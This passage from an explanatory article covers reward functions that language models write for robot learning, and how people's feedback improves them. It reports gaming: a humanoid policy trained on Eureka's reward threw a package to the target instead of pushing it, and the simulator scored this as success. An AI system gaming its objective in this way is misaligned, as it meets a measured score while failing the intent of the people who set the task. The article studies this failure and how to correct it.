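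In one test, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. A policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package there, which the simulator counted as a success. An early policy from RDA pushed with its torso. The vision model gave the small task of placing both hands on the box a rating of 0.5 and reported that the contact was weak. In the next version of the reward, progress counted only if both hands were touching the box:

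reward for pushing = forward progress × min(left contact, right contact)

If one hand isn't touching the box, the smaller of the two contact values is 0 and the robot gets no reward for moving it. The language model wrote this interaction into the reward in response to a specific failure that a sum had allowed. Over the following rounds, the rating for how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The robot had already been delivering the box every time, so a search guided only by success would have had nothing left to improve.

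Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka averaged 0.47, but RDA succeeded less often (42% against 52%). Some of Eureka's extra successes may be similar to the package-throwing example. GPT-5 guided RDA's search and a different vision model, GPT-4.1, gave the final ratings, so the 0.70 is a model's rating of the behaviour, not a human one.

The system still had trouble when one small task got in the way of the next. In basketball, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. A sum of separate terms doesn't capture that holding the ball helps before the throw but hinders the robot when it needs to let go.

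A vision model also can't judge what a video doesn't show. In BIRD, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task agreed well with the scores for simple arm movements (a rank correlation of 0.78), but much less well for care robots (0.36), partly because viewers couldn't always tell whether the tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard. The vision model's ratings were furthest from the scores for the best policies, where a search depends most on distinguishing good from very good. BIRD recommends giving the vision model measurements such as speed as well as video, but someone has to know which measurements matter.

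### What people still supply

A language model can suggest factors that its user never mentioned, because it was trained on a great deal of text about how people do things. In the Gran Turismo study, for example, the instruction was only to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and the language model had to work out what that involved. The researchers counted a driver as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five copies of GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that can beat top human players.

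When a person commented on the best driver after each round, all ten searches produced valid drivers, and three of those drivers beat GT Sophy on average finishing position. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten drivers were valid. The person's few remarks had kept the drivers from bumping into other cars or cutting corners too often.

A few comments from a person can also produce behavior that people prefer to the highest-scoring behavior. In the Eureka study, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. When 20 people compared the result with the highest-scoring runner, a large majority preferred the one shaped by the comments, although it was slower. Its gait was steadier and safer, which the original score did not measure.

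For real robots, people may supply examples. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that build a reward from camera images, such as one that detects whether a robot has fastened a zip tie. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the detector must be. The agent does the rest, including choosing how to crop the image and filter out the background. To reward pin insertion, it combined visual alignment, depth and contact force without anyone telling it how. But if the tie has crushed the cable in every recorded success, the agent has no reason to treat a crushed cable as a failure.
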